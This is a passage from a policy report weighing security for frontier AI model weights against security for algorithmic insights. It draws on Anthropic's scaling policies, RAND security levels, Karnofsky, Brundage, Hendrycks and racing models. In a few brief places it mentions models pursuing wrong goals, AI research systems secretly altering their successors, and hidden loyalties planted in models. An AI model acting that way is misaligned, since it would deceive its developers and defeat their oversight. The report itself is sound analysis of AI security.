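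Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected the next day. Outsiders could not tell how many employees the exclusion covered, and he suspected it might be a high fraction of them. If so, he doubted Anthropic could still keep out organised criminals, who typically hack an employee and use that person's access. He also thought the company's staff could no longer test its security simply by asking themselves how easily they could steal the weights.

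According to Greenblatt, Anthropic defended the change partly by arguing that the risks from a model able to automate junior research work did not depend on theft. This argument has some logic, because at that threshold Anthropic also required itself to explain how it had dealt with models that pursue the wrong goals, and such a model can do harm without being stolen. Anthropic held that theft contributed little to the risk of amateurs making biological or chemical weapons.

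Greenblatt replied that a model above the research threshold could seriously accelerate AI development, because it would be fast, cheap and better than people at some narrow tasks. The risk might increase a great deal if hostile or less careful developers obtained it. He guessed that a model just over the threshold would make AI research about 1.5 times as fast, and he read the forecasting scenario AI 2027 as implying about 2 times. A year's research would then take eight months or six months, respectively. A rival whose own models already sped up its research would gain less from the theft.

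He also pointed out that ASL-3 had to be good enough for every model between its threshold and the ASL-4 threshold. He thought Anthropic might not require ASL-4 until a model made research about five times as fast. In his view, even ASL-4 would not withstand a state's highest-effort attacks, and a large research speed-up would give states an obvious motive to attempt them. He proposed that the junior-researcher threshold trigger ASL-4 instead.

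Anthropic and Greenblatt disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Anthropic's policy required protection against states once a model dramatically accelerated progress, so it accepted that theft matters when the speedup is large enough. They disagreed about whether a speedup of 1.5 or 2 times is enough. Greenblatt has the stronger argument if the aim is to deny rivals a head start, since saving four months on each year of progress is a large gain for a competitor who trails by less than a year. Anthropic's position is easier to defend for a company mainly concerned with weapons and models that go wrong.

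Greenblatt also answered the objection that someone else will release such a model anyway, or train one with worse security. He granted that this might happen, but replied that Anthropic had meant its policy to describe what would keep risks acceptable if every developer followed a similar one, and a rule that assumes others will leak cannot do that. This supports the standard as one for the whole industry to follow, but it does not show that one company's security does much good while others ignore the standard. The head-start argument is a more direct reply, because even if someone else releases such a model later, a rival will still have spent months without it.

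He wrote that a temporary period of lower security for Opus 4 was not a big deal, but he was concerned about the rule for its successors. Anthropic has since replaced that rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company now links its threshold for automated research to goals on a public roadmap.

### What counts as success

A company that wants to prevent misuse and one that wants to deny rivals a head start may buy much the same security equipment, but they would disagree about what counts as success.

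| | Preventing misuse | Denying a head start |
|---|---|---|
| Whom to stop | Anyone who would do harm with the model, including small criminal groups | States and rival developers with the chips and staff to build on it |
| Models to guard first | Those with dangerous skills and few safeguards | Those ahead of anything public, above all models used for AI research |
| When a theft stops mattering | When an open model can do the same damage | Perhaps never, if the rival has used it to build something better |
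| Value of a delay | Depends on what defenders repair in the meantime | Each month is one in which the rival works without the model |
| What else to guard | Safeguards on the public version | Algorithmic insights, training systems and in-house access |

A criminal gang can use stolen weights to attack a hospital but not to train the next frontier model. Denying rivals a head start therefore means defending against fewer attackers, but they are the hardest to stop. RAND describes a top-priority state operation as the equivalent of about 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3. It recommends at least the equivalent of SL4 for in-house models that are riskier than a company's best public model, but SL4 would still not stop an operation of that size.

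The task is somewhat easier because delaying a theft reduces the rival's head start. Suppose a developer uses a model in-house for six months before releasing it, and a stolen copy would let a rival do research twice as fast as it could with its own tools. A rival that steals the model on the first day gains six months of extra research by the release date, while one that steals it after three months gains only three. A theft on release day gains the rival nothing, provided the public version is equally useful for research. A defence that fails after three months therefore prevents half the loss, even though it would fail a pass-or-fail test.

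The proviso is important because developers may not release the ability that rivals want. The America First Policy Institute describes Fable 5 as a version of Mythos with reduced abilities in hacking, biology and AI research, among other areas. A rival who could buy Fable 5 would not get all of Mythos's help with research, so Mythos would still be worth stealing after Fable 5's public launch. For a model like this, protection matters most until rivals can get the research ability, which may be much later than the launch.

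People who expect very large speed-ups in AI research have tried to say how much delay would be enough. In one online exchange, a participant argued that a model that made AI research ten times as fast would call for SL5, a level of security at which even one of China's three most important hacking operations of the year would have an 80 to 90% chance of failing over two years. The participant thought this level might matter less if the model only multiplied research labour tenfold and something else held progress back. Another participant, who had worked in formal security, did not believe anyone could protect a file in daily use for that long. This participant preferred to plan for what happens after a theft, because the necessary isolation would more or less shut a company down. Two years is a demanding target for a model whose in-house lead may last only months. A developer that needed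 to protect a model for six months would face the same attackers for a quarter of the time, though it would need to protect its next model immediately afterwards.

### Preventing misuse is still a reason

Misuse is still a serious concern. *Closing the AI Security Gap* calls for stronger protection of in-house models largely because a thief could use them for cyberattacks or to start a new pandemic. It says a jump in biological ability as large as Mythos's jump in hacking is plausible within six to twelve months. Biological defences take longer to develop and deploy than software patches, so a model stolen before its release could do harm for longer in biology than in hacking.

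The two aims overlap when a state intends to attack with the model. The America First Policy Institute points out that if an adversary steals a model that the American government has never had access to, that model may have better hacking and bioweapons abilities than any that the defenders of American infrastructure are using. A two-month lead over those defenders could be enough for an operation that a state had already prepared.

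A model stolen for research can also end up being misused by others. Greenblatt made this point about the weapons risk that Anthropic had played down. If developers have other reasons to steal a model, copies may spread widely, and people may later learn to get more dangerous help from them. A rival lab that wanted only faster research would still have to guard its copy against other thieves.

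## The view that other security work should come before the weights

Some people who accept that a head start matters doubt that guarding weights is the best way to keep one. A developer could keep its weights safe and still lose its head start if a rival learned how it builds its models. They argue that a rival may gain more from these algorithmic insights than from any single model. They also argue that general security should come first because the strictest protection for weights is very expensive and achieves little when only one company has it.

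### What a year of insights is worth

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a companion to RAND's report on weights, sorts algorithmic insights by the stage at which they help. Some, such as a better network design or a new way of cleaning data, improve training. Others improve a model after its main training or make a finished model cheaper to run.

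Supporters of this view cite an estimate that the computing power language models need for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. At that rate, the computing power needed after t months is 2^(−t/8) of the original amount, which after a year is 2^(−1.5), or about 35%. A developer with that year's insights therefore gets about 2.8 times as much out of the same chips as one without them.

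Suppose a rival with $100 million to spend on computing steals a leader's last twelve months of insights. The rival had none of these insights, but its own researchers would have rediscovered them at a steady pace over the following year. The table shows how the value of the theft declines over time.

| Months since the theft | Insights the rival would still lack without it | What $100 million of computing is worth with them |
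|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months' worth | $283 million |
| 3 | 9 months' worth | $218 million |
| 6 | 6 months' worth | $168 million |
| 9 | 3 months' worth | $130 million |
| 12 | None | $100 million |

After six months the rival has lost almost two thirds of its initial gain. But the table assumes that its researchers do nothing useful with the time saved. If they spend the year looking for new methods instead of rediscovering old ones, and are as good at it as the leader's researchers, the rival keeps the whole year it gained. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call this a "generative advantage". Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more answers like the ones they prefer. Someone who stole the technique before its publication would have gained no new model, but could have improved every language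 model they trained afterwards.

The figure of 2.8 is probably too high an estimate of the gain from a theft. The historical rate includes progress from published methods that a rival can use without stealing anything, such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. If half of a year's progress is public, the secret half accounts for a factor of about 1.7. The gain also varies widely around the average, since some insights give an advantage for weeks and others for years.

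Insights also multiply the computing power a rival already has, so they are worth little to a rival with few chips. Even after stealing every method the leader uses, a developer with a tenth of the leader's chips would have only a tenth of the leader's effective computing power. Training compute for frontier models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, so a year of insights raises effective computing power by roughly as much as eight months of that growth.

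Supporters of this view cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek to show how much good methods can help a company with less hardware. Its V3 and R1 models reportedly competed with leading American models on several benchmarks after using about a tenth of the computing power and budget. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Secrets also lose value because capable rivals find some methods themselves, as DeepSeek did.

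### Why insights are harder to lock up

A company can keep weights on a few servers and forbid copies elsewhere, but it can't do this with insights, which researchers need for their work and which are scattered across laptops, slides and memories. Outsiders can also work out some insights from a product's behaviour. For instance, the idea of a reasoning model was easy to notice and copy once such models were on sale.

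The most valuable insights are not always the hardest to steal. A complete training system may run to tens of thousands of lines of code, which makes it somewhat harder to steal. But the idea behind the transformer is compact, and participants in a RAND workshop said a similar idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

At the workshop, in May 2025, 20 specialists in AI and security rated how feasible each kind of attack would be for attackers of different strengths. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues combined these ratings with published cases to build a list of 44 methods. Most of the methods also threaten weights, but six are specific to insights, including reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder, drawing secrets out in conversation and learning them from former employees. The participants worried most about people, who might be recruited by spies or talk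 too much. They thought even amateurs could exploit former employees, exposed passwords and badly configured systems.

In-house AI creates another way for secrets to leak. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may reveal a secret method to an employee who has no permission to see it.

The main defence is to divide the knowledge, so that no one person or machine holds all of it. RAND proposes five levels of protection for insights, designed for the same five classes of attacker as its levels for weights. At the second level, a company shares sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At the fourth, it bans outside devices from secure research areas, restricts staff travel and masks sound at the windows. At the fifth, nobody may work on insights from home, staff may have to live on site, and nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive groups. AI researchers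 often combine ideas from different areas, so a company that went this far would probably slow its research and lose part of the lead it was trying to protect.

| | Weights | Algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|
| What a thief has at once | A working model | Knowledge, but nothing to run |
| What a thief still needs | Chips to run it | Chips, data and engineers to train a model |
| When the value runs out | When other models match it | When others find the same method or a better one |
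| Where a thief must look | Servers | Laptops, documents, conversations and memories |
| Main defence | Few copies, with tight limits on moving them | Dividing knowledge among staff |

Protecting insights also requires protecting weights. RAND's levels for insights are meant for companies that already protect their models to a suitable level, partly because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them, though Banerjee thinks they reveal few. A company may still aim for a higher level for one than for the other. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention the fourth level for weights and the second for insights as a reasonable combination for a company that thinks its weights are the more likely target. Greater value to a thief is therefore a weak reason to spend more on guarding insights if the money buys much less protection for them than for weights.

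### Karnofsky's argument from cost

The argument about cost comes from Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, a company that tried to meet a demanding standard for protecting its weights. He co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and led the development of the third version of Anthropic's safety policy. His wife is Anthropic's president, which gives him a large financial stake in the company.

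Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and Karnofsky (2026) gave his own reasons for the change the same day in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks the previous policy did good by leading Anthropic to build up its security staff faster, but that the staff then concentrated on a few measures, above all limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems. He still considers those limits "a pretty good bet", but worries that they drew effort away from what he calls the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that help against all sorts of attack. He gives no figures for this, so his insider's judgement is hard to check.

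Anthropic's employees also disagreed about the goal, a disagreement similar to the dispute over which insiders the ASL-3 standard covered. Some thought that even skilled technical colleagues with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks the company probably meets even without the limits on outgoing data. If he is right, the company didn't need those limits to meet the lower standard, and they weren't enough to meet the higher one.

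Karnofsky expected the next standard, protection against state-backed attackers, to be far more burdensome. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would reach the abilities that triggered this standard. He sees no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He opposes the company doing either unilaterally, because he expects other developers to carry on.

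He also says that because the target was unreachable, the people working towards it could either gamble on bold projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement did not apply soon. He felt enormous pressure to find that a model had not crossed the threshold, because finding that it had would have forced a pause. He doesn't think this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

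Karnofsky supports his pessimism with RAND's 2024 judgement that SL5 was not yet possible. That is good evidence about a model that a leading state has made one of its top targets, but weaker evidence about SL4, the less demanding level that Anthropic now recommends. The claim that two years is too short for SL4 depends mostly on Karnofsky's own judgement, and he says he is not a security expert.

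A commenter on Karnofsky's post agreed with him about feasibility but was angry about the rest of the post. The commenter, who claims only an amateur background in computer security, had long told Anthropic employees that they could not withstand state hackers. The employees had replied that the company was on track to withstand such attacks and would pause if it failed. The commenter regards the new policy as a broken promise.

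### Ten companies with similar models

Karnofsky also makes an argument that would apply even if protection were cheap. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he distinguishes confidentiality from integrity. Confidentiality means attackers can't obtain a company's secrets. Integrity means they can't stop its models from working or tamper with them, for example by planting a hidden loyalty to someone else.

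He imagines ten companies with similarly capable models. If three of them make their weights impossible to steal, a state can steal from one of the other seven, and the world is hardly safer. But if three protect their models from sabotage, those three remain reliable even if attackers sabotage the other seven. Each additional company that does this adds to the benefit, and one that can prove it has done so may win customers from the rest. The same protection also helps guard against the risk that AI systems doing research for their developer secretly alter their successors.

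The argument about theft works only if the companies' models are similar. Suppose one company's unreleased model is six months ahead of everyone else's. If that company alone protects its weights, a thief has to settle for a model six months behind, which is what people who want to deny rivals a head start hope to achieve. Protecting the second or third company's weights would do much less.

The same reasoning counts against guarding insights. If three companies have found the same training method, a spy needs only one talkative employee at one of them. So a developer that accepts Karnofsky's argument and moves budget away from weights has a better reason to spend it on preventing sabotage and on ordinary security than on guarding insights, because those measures make its own models more reliable whatever other companies do.

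Karnofsky also told 80,000 Hours that companies had overrated one reason for guarding weights, the risk that a lone terrorist steals a model to make a biological weapon. The terrorist would have to steal the weights, retrain the model and run it. Karnofsky thinks anyone with the resources for that probably has an easier way to make such a weapon.

### What Anthropic changed in its policy

The new policy separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from what it promises to do on its own. GovAI explains that SL4 is now one of those recommendations. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause if it could not meet the required standard, but did not lower any protection it already had.

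Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, sets a threshold for when AI can automate AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. Anthropic will also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Anthropic says every frontier developer should then be able to argue strongly that even a leading state could not do significantly more catastrophic harm by stealing its weights. It expects this to require security roughly at SL4. It also says developers should be able to withstand malicious insiders, including their own chief executive.

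Anthropic promises less for itself. It plans "moonshot R&D for security", meaning ambitious and possibly unconventional projects to find ways to stop the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central records of all critical work on its models and to have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. The records fit Karnofsky's preference for general security because they could help catch someone stealing weights, copying a training method or sabotaging a model. The research projects might produce useful results without making any present model safer. Anthropic describes such plans as public goals on which it will grade itself, not as hard commitments.

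The one important exception applies when Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It then promises to delay development and release until it can make the strong argument for safety. The promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. This makes sense given the ten-company example, because one company's protection achieves most when it is ahead. However, Anthropic judges for itself whether it is ahead, and concedes that it will often lack the information to tell.

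### Brundage's defence of guarding weights

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, defended weight security in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* (2025), the year before Karnofsky's post. He half-jokingly defines a security doomer as someone who thinks that AI can't be protected from the most skilled state attackers, or that protecting it would slow research too much to be worthwhile. He calls this position reasonable but thinks it overlooks how well suited weights are to protection.

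Weights are very large, and few people need direct access to them. Brundage gives the conservative example of a model with a trillion parameters, which would fill a few terabytes. If the file is two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 23 days of uninterrupted copying. At that rate, a one-page description of a training method would take a fraction of a second. Nearly everyone who uses a model, including the company's own researchers, only needs to get answers from it or adjust it, and can do both without direct access to the file.

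Brundage compares weights to the private keys that secure online commerce. Some of these keys would be worth billions of dollars to a thief, yet their owners routinely keep them safe while the whole world relies on them. Wide use and strict protection can therefore go together, but weights are harder to protect because a key can stay inside one sealed device, while a large model has to be loaded onto many chips to run. One possible solution is confidential computing, in which chips protect data even while they process it. Brundage acknowledges that it did not yet work for models of commercial size and asks governments and philanthropists to help pay for its development.

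He suspects most insights would be too costly to protect, because a person can pass one on in a sentence or two. But he argues that insights are valuable only when someone uses them on chips to make better weights or get more out of existing ones, and governments can control chips more easily than ideas.

Whether a developer should protect its weights or its training methods first depends on who is likely to steal from it. A rival that is short of chips can't do much with a stolen training method, but stolen weights let it skip the expensive training altogether. A rival with plenty of chips could use a stolen method to train its own model, however well the leader guarded its weights.

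Brundage would reserve the strictest protection for the few models that most need it. Several people would have to approve any transfer of those weights out of the data centre, equipment at both ends of each cable would let through only certain kinds of data, and guards would watch anyone who went near the chips. He hopes to make a model more expensive to steal than to recreate, which gets harder as training costs rise. He expected training runs would soon cost more than Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, which reportedly cost about a billion dollars. A state with that much to spend might then find theft cheaper than training unless defences improved.

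### Where the two sides agree

Karnofsky still calls weight security "extremely important", and Brundage calls normal security critical for frontier companies. Both accept that the strongest protection would slow a company down. Brundage says a measure that halved the speed of research would be untenable, and that companies could not require security clearances for everyone because many essential staff are not American citizens. Both think one company can't solve the problem alone, but Karnofsky sees the solution in regulation that binds every developer, while Brundage sees it in shared research and public money.

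The experts RAND consulted divided in much the same way. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that some stressed the need for strong security and others stressed its cost, but the two groups mostly did not dispute each other's points.

A developer could still do a good deal first under either view. RAND's two lowest levels for insights include encrypted laptops, sharing on a need-to-know basis and proper procedures for departing employees. These measures are cheap and also make it harder for an intruder to reach the weights. The third level includes monitoring insiders and banning personal devices for research, which begin to interfere with people's work.

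The disagreement is about what to do after that. Karnofsky describes what it would take to make a whole company secure enough to stop a state by a deadline, while Brundage describes what it would take to wall off a few models, and thinks nobody will know how little that could be until companies try. His plan is easiest for a model that few people use and that needs little access to the rest of the company. It is harder for a model that does AI research, which needs wide access and which researchers may use all day. An intruder who gained control of such a model could ask it about the company's methods without copying the weights.

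## The view that protecting a lead can make a race more dangerous

People who want to deny rivals a head start argue mainly from the leader's point of view, and it is less clear that anyone else benefits. If nobody can steal the winner's model, finishing first becomes more valuable and finishing second becomes worse, so every competitor has a stronger reason to hurry and may cut back on safety work.

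Suppose two states are racing to build a very powerful AI system. If the loser can easily steal the winner's weights, both will soon have the system, so neither has much reason to take risks to finish first. In this example, sole possession is worth 100 to a state, shared possession is worth 40 to each, and not having the system is worth 0. If the state that finishes second steals the weights with probability p, finishing first is worth 100 × (1 − p) + 40 × p, and finishing second is worth 40 × p. A state therefore gains 100 × (1 − p) by finishing first.

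| Chance of theft (p) | Value of finishing first | Value of finishing second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 52 | 32 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 94 | 4 | 90 |

Better security on both sides raises the difference between finishing first and second from 20 to 90. The difference also rises, but by less, when only one side improves. If state A cuts the chance that its weights are stolen to 0.1 while state B's stays at 0.8, A gains 62 by finishing first instead of second. B gains 48, up from 20, because it can no longer count on stealing A's system if it loses.

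A bigger prize doesn't by itself make either state worse off. If each has an even chance of winning, its expected payoff is 42 when theft is easy and 49 when theft is hard. But a fiercer race would leave both worse off if it reduced each state's payoff by more than 7, through extra spending or a higher risk of disaster. The gain also depends on the example's assumption that the two states get less in total when they share (80) than when one has sole possession (100). If shared possession were worth 60 to each state, better security would lower each state's expected payoff from 58 to 51.

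The example treats theft as immediate and complete, though a thief may need months to get the weights and may lack the chips to make full use of them. It also assumes that both states know p. A leader that overrated its own security would race as though p were 0.1 while its rival stole the weights anyway. Companies also compete for customers and investors, so they would probably hurry even if theft were easy. Security would then add less to the race than the jump from 20 to 90 suggests. Protecting weights plausibly increases the incentive to race, but we can't tell from these numbers whether that drawback outweighs the benefit.

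### Sabotage as an alternative to theft

A state that can't steal its rival's model may try to wreck it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI co-founder Alexandr Wang, predicts that states will disable a rival's AI project rather than let it win outright. They reason that a rival with vastly more powerful AI threatens a state's survival whether it loses control of the AI or keeps control and dominates everyone else. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

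They list hostile acts in order of escalation. The first step is spying on a developer's messages, staff devices and buildings. The second includes stealing weights and secretly spoiling training runs, for instance through an insider who tampers with the data. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so the owner of a spoiled one might blame bad luck. Open cyberattacks on data centres and their power plants come next, followed by physical attacks and then wider hostilities.

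For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues advise developers to secure weights against well-resourced terrorists and insiders who would leak a model out of conviction, which is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, but not to try to keep out the most capable states. They say that keeping those states out could take years of extreme effort. Companies would have to remove their Chinese researchers, who make up at least a tenth of the research staff at most American AI companies, and move everyone else to an isolated site. Hendrycks and colleagues think such measures would fail, damage American competitiveness and raise the risk of escalation. They also worry less about a rival superpower with a stolen copy than about dangerous weights that anyone can download, because terrorists are far more likely than states to make a biological weapon.

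Hendrycks and colleagues would like understandings that nobody will build heavily fortified data centres, and they draw a parallel with missile defence. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against nuclear missiles, because a side that felt safe from retaliation might have been tempted to strike first.

The parallel with weight security is imperfect, because fortifying a data centre protects against sabotage rather than theft. But many measures, such as vetting insiders and isolating networks, protect against both. This is a real reason for concern about SL5, because if such measures worked against a state, a frightened rival could no longer use covert methods and would have only open, more escalatory attacks left.

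The risk of sabotage is a weaker reason to leave weights exposed. A state that can reach a model well enough to copy it can often damage it too, and might do both. States also don't always strike when a rival is about to gain a decisive weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it didn't go ahead. The cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme is a precedent for striking.

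The danger also depends on the size of the lead. Hendrycks and colleagues write about a bid for lasting dominance. A company whose in-house model is a couple of months ahead may not seem to be making such a bid, but it might if the model could do AI research by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that even a tenfold speed-up in research would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

They also suggest that states could reassure rivals by allowing inspections instead of handing over the weights. An AI system might examine a project's code on site and report only whether the project is building a destabilising new model, though they call this idea speculative. If it worked, a state could protect its weights closely, and its rivals would have less need to guess what it was doing.

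### Who would hold the power

A secure lead gives power to whoever controls the leading model, possibly a very small group. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if only one state had superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks), it could reshape world affairs on its own terms. At home, AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government impossible to remove.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined the same danger by asking what happens when developers instead publish their code and scientific ideas freely. His *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) finds that openness makes it less likely that one developer will become powerful enough to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI. Elon Musk gave a similar reason for helping to found OpenAI. He thought the best defence against misuse of AI was "to empower as many people as possible" to have it.

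Theft is a poor substitute for openness because the public still has no access to the model. If a rival government steals an unreleased model, two groups have it instead of one. This makes it harder for the original owner to dominate other states, but if the thief is a repressive government, its citizens may be worse off.

Bostrom recommends openness only about some things. He thinks sharing safety techniques is clearly good, provided it doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomes openness about a developer's goals and how it governs itself. He is much more doubtful about publishing source code and scientific methods once AI is very advanced, because that would narrow the gap between competitors. Openness about what AI can do helps society prepare, but it may speed up the race, and it would show a government when to take over a leading project.

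A developer could follow most of this advice while keeping its weights secure. It could tell regulators what its unreleased models can do and who may use them without giving anyone a copy. Strict access limits can also reduce the risk of a takeover from within if they apply to the developer's leaders. Anthropic recommends such a limit when it says developers should be able to withstand their own chief executive. Fear of concentrated power is therefore a better argument against keeping unreleased models secret than against protecting their weights.

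### A lead as time for safety work

A secure lead could instead make the race safer, because the leader can slow down without being overtaken. Bostrom imagines that some of the work needed to control an advanced AI takes six months and can start only once the rest of the system is finished. In a close race, a team that stops to do this work may lose its lead to a less careful one. A larger lead also lets a developer accept a safer system that performs worse, perhaps one that runs a hundred times slower, until it finds a better method. In the meantime, the developer could try to reach an agreement with its competitors.

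Bostrom is writing about publication, but theft closes the gap between competitors in a similar way. A developer eight months ahead of its nearest rival could spend six months on control and still be two months ahead. If the rival stole the unfinished system on the first day, the developer would lose its lead, and the rival would have a copy without the six months of safety work. Theft also increases the number of developers near the front. Bostrom expects that a large enough group will include at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

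*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. The model draws each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. That team's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

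A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams with an enmity of 0 don't mind who wins, while at an enmity of 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on skill and the less a team can gain by cutting corners on safety.

Suppose every team knows how capable the others are, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ in capability. If the second team lets the leader win, it can expect s × (1 − e), where s is the leader's safety and e is the enmity between the teams. To overtake, it has to drop its own safety below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ. Overtaking isn't worthwhile as long as s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its safety at Δ/e, or at 1 if Δ is larger than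 e.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the gap doubles to 0.6 or the enmity halves to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

Weight security could affect both the gap and enmity. Preventing theft during the race keeps the gap large, which makes the leader safer. Preventing theft of the finished system raises enmity, because the loser can no longer hope to share it. The earlier example gives a rough estimate of the second effect, if each state considers being left without the system as bad as a disaster. Enmity is then 1 − 32/52, or about 0.38, when theft is easy, and 1 − 4/94, or about 0.96, when it is hard. The gap would have to be about two and a half times as large to keep the leader as safe as before.

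This is only an illustration, because Armstrong and colleagues did not include theft in their model. But it shows how the argument about racing and the argument about time for safety can both be right. Security might widen the gap by much more than two and a half times if a rival could otherwise steal an unfinished model and nearly catch up, but it would do little to widen it if the rival lacked the chips or staff to use the model.

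### What rivals know about each other

The effect of information is less obvious. Armstrong and colleagues compare races in which teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, with races in which they know only their own or everyone's. The table uses their formulas to calculate the chance of disaster with two teams.

| Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity (e) | Teams know nothing | Teams know only their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
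|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The race is always safest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks only if it is weak, so a dangerous winner emerges only when all the teams are weak. If teams also know their rivals' capabilities, even a strong team takes risks when a rival is close behind. When skill matters a lot, a close contest is more likely than one in which every team is weak, so knowing everyone's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own. When enmity is low and skill matters less, as in the third row, knowing everyone's capability can be safer.

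Adding teams usually raises the risk. With μ and e both at 1 and every team's capability public, going from two teams to five raises it from 67% to 83%.

A spy who steals a model also learns how good it is, so keeping that knowledge from rivals might reduce the danger in a hostile race decided mostly by skill. This conflicts with the argument about sabotage, because a state that can't see how far its rival has got may assume the worst and attack. The formal model doesn't resolve the conflict, since its teams can't attack one another. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that teams would need for any agreement to slow down together.

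Competitors may be able to lower enmity while still guarding against theft. Bostrom suggests that they own shares in one another, set up joint research ventures or pledge to work together. Developers who expect to benefit fully from advanced AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. In the formal model, a believable promise to share the benefits would lower e without changing Δ. Such a promise is hard to make believable. Bostrom points out that a policy of openness can't serve as a commitment if the developer can reverse it later.

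### Whether the leader would slow down

In the formal model, the leader takes as many precautions as its lead allows, because it would lose everything in a disaster and gains nothing by winning sooner. A real developer does gain by moving faster, because it can sell more and, if its model speeds up AI research, use the model to get further ahead. If it uses a six-month lead to build the next system six months sooner, protecting its weights does not make that system safer.

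Anthropic has promised to delay a model able to automate AI research, but only while the company is clearly ahead. Bostrom's argument requires this kind of commitment. The promise is some evidence that a developer is more willing to slow down when it has a secure lead, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic would do so, because a cautious management could always conclude that the lead isn't big enough. If a rival could steal Anthropic's latest model, that would add to the reasons Karnofsky gives for not pausing alone.

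In a more concrete case, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to partners who would use it to repair software. The company used its lead to make other people safer, and probably gave up some sales. But holding back a release is different from slowing research, and a successor to Mythos had reportedly finished training within three months.

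## How far unreleased models are ahead of open ones

An unreleased model is ahead of everything free to download by the internal lead (the time until its developer releases it) plus the open lag (the time from that release until an open model matches it). Outsiders can measure the open lag fairly well because both models' release dates are public. They have to estimate the internal lead from the little that developers disclose.

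### The open lag in general ability

In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since the start of the year. Epoch scores models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. An earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months.

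The result depends heavily on what counts as "significantly better". Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher than the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the open model must simply have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. The size of the gap leads to a similar estimate. Open models were 8 points behind on average, and a separate Epoch analysis found that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, closed models take about seven months to gain 8 points. An open model might therefore be as good as a given closed one after four months, and probably is after six or seven.

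Epoch counts back from the open model's release, but someone who steals a particular model wants to know how long it will stay unmatched, which means counting forward from that model's release. The two counts can differ a lot. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index, between GPT-5 at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5. Counting back to November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro became the first closed model to score higher, gives a lag of five months. Counting forward from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 gives more than eight. Scores this close are within the margin of error, though, and Kimi K2.5, at 148.2 in January, may already have been as good as GPT-5.

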